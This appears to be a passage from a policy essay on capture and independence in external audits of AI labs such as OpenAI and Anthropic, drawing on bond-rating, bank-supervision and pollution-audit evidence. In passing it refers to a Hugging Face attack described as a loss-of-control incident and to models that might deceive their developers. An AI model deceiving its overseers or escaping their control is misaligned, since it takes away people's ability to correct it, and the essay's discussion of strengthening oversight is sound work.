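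Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader assessment. METR wanted to survey misaligned behaviour widely, but the agreed first phase covers one training run.

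OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for resolving disputes, confirming what employees say and disclosing conflicts of interest. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

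The access improves on what OpenAI offered a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as evaluations of frontier models, whereas the new groups will also examine training data and monitoring records. Thezvi seems right that the agreements are worth having and may well satisfy the accord, but do not meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

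Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October argue that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason for their dismissal was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He does not judge whether this was justified. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody, he wrote, had a good answer.

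Dismissed employees may hold a grudge, but the terms that Apollo and Transluce published support much of what these three say. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could weaken the new assessments. Engineers who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over information shared with outsiders will probably say less to Apollo, whether or not they are on the approved list. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of relying on self-policing. OpenAI could limit the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows them in good faith.

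A court may eventually see more than any of the assessors. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state can ask for internal messages in a lawsuit, and a judge can order the company to produce them.

### Capture through money

Bond ratings offer unusually clear evidence of what happens when the firm under review pays the reviewer. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid it, and rose to match after it began charging issuers. The increase occurred only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit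 quality, where S&P had the most to gain by being generous.

An AI auditor that depended on fees would be under more pressure than a rating agency because it would have few possible clients. With three to six companies at the frontier, it would lose a sixth to a third of its market if one left.

According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic says evaluators of frontier models should be independent of the developer, for example by not owning its shares or receiving funding from it. METR took no payment for its November study, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, but both use computing power or models that the developers provide free. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* shows that developers were already giving METR credits for computing power before it had any formal arrangement to audit them.

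Evaluators also depend on developers for access, which donors cannot provide. A group that specialises in working inside AI companies would have little work if they stopped inviting it. METR's experience with Anthropic is fairly reassuring. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic had not adequately supported a central claim about risk, and five months later Anthropic gave it wider access. But one company's response to one critical review does not show how it would treat a report that threatened a major release.

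Some evaluators have other business with the companies they assess. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is due to evaluate Anthropic's models, and in December 2025 Accenture formed a group with Anthropic to help other companies adopt Claude. Goodfire's work at OpenAI will mainly serve the company's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. That work may be very useful, but it resembles consulting more than auditing. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies whose accounts they audit. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned it down.

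### Capture through familiarity

An auditor who takes no money from a company can still come to see things as the company does. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised large banks before the financial crisis. Staff he interviewed described supervisors who deferred to the banks and avoided confrontation. One said that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. The report relied on staff recollections after the crisis, so it is weaker evidence than the bond study. However, staff at Silicon Valley Bank's supervisor described similar pressure 14 years later.

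The prospect of a job in the industry may weaken oversight less than people assume. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of US bank regulators and found that more of them moved to banks in periods of strict enforcement. If regulators were trading leniency for future jobs, fewer should have moved in those periods. The result fits the idea that banks hire people who understand demanding rules, which would give regulators a reason to be strict, or at least to make the rules complicated.

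Familiarity may be harder to avoid in AI safety, where evaluators and developers' safety staff often move in the same professional circles and agree on which dangers matter. An evaluator who has worked closely with a company's researchers for months, as METR did for its November study, may find it awkward to write that the researchers' analysis is wrong.

### What the remedies cost in expertise

**Rotation** replaces auditors before they grow too close to the developer. Suppose an auditor needs six months to learn a developer's systems. If auditors move on after two years, they spend a quarter of their time learning, so a team of six has on average 1.5 people who are not yet fully effective. With the NRC's limit of seven years, the share of time spent learning falls to 7%.

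New auditors also miss things. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004) that fraud in company accounts was more likely during an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no evidence that it became more likely after a long relationship. This is a good reason to rotate individuals one at a time, so that some experienced people remain on the team. Replacing the whole organisation would lose far more knowledge, and few other organisations could take over.

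**Cooling-off periods** bar auditors from working for a company they audited until some time after they leave their auditing job. US law imposes a one-year period on senior bank examiners. In AI, a similar rule could also ease developers' fear that evaluators will take secrets to their rivals. But skilled people may refuse to become evaluators if it keeps them from the best-paid jobs in their field. The evaluator's employer could pay them during the wait. If staff stay for three years on average and then receive a year's pay, this adds a third to salary costs.

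In an **outside review of findings**, a second group of experts examines the evidence. They can read the unredacted report, repeat some of the tests and ask why the auditors dropped a finding. This takes less expert time than rotation because reviewers need only part of the time that auditors do, but they have to come from the same small pool. They should also come from outside the company. The OpenAI committee that will receive Transluce's full report can act on it, but the committee is part of the company being assessed.

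With **pooled funding**, every developer pays into a common fund, usually through a levy, and the fund pays the auditors. With **independent appointment**, a regulator or another outside body chooses the auditor. The best test of these two remedies comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the firms that measured their emissions. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

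Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though the true level was usually higher. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers introduced all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A smoke measurement is also much easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer.

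Pooled funding need not reduce expertise if the fixed fee is high enough to keep the people who could earn most elsewhere. Independent appointment is harder because evaluators specialise. A random draw might send SecureBio's biologists to test software that monitors coding agents. The appointing body would have to draw from a shortlist for each topic, and excluding groups with conflicts of interest might leave only one or two names. The developer could object to an individual on security grounds, as OpenAI can with Transluce's staff, but someone else should decide whether the objection is valid.

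Pooled funding and independent appointment seem the most useful remedies, because they remove a developer's power to reward a lenient auditor. Neither guarantees access, so a regulator would also need to require developers to admit the auditors it appoints. Until then, outside review is the easiest remedy to adopt, since developers and auditors could add it to their existing contracts.

### How many auditors there are

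Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he responds to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners by pointing out that large banks get whole teams and have gone through decades of examinations. In 2014, the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks were about three times as big as METR's, which supports his point.

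Six people working 2,000 hours each would provide 12,000 hours a year, about six times the baseline inspection hours at a typical two-reactor nuclear site before the recent cuts. But reactors change slowly and the NRC's inspectors follow procedures refined over decades, whereas METR's team has to develop its methods while the company changes its models. The team could probably examine a few important questions thoroughly, such as whether monitors cover the most capable agents, but would have to leave much of the company unexamined.

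METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which helps it notice when one company has solved a problem the other still has, though confidentiality may prevent it from saying so. But if METR's methods miss a type of problem, they will miss it at both companies. Other groups will need to repeat some of its work with different methods.

Money is the easier shortage to fix. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including salary, equipment and support, covering five developers with teams as large as the Federal Reserve's (about 90 people in all) would cost $45 million a year. By comparison, METR raised $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund, to spend over several years. Computing power would add to the cost, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. Even so, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could pay for 20 evaluators with 0.05% of that revenue.

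Finding and keeping the people would take longer. Suppose 25 people can now lead this kind of work, and each trains one newcomer a year. If nobody left, there would be 100 in two years. If a third of them left each year, perhaps for better-paid jobs at the companies they audit, reaching 100 would take about five years.
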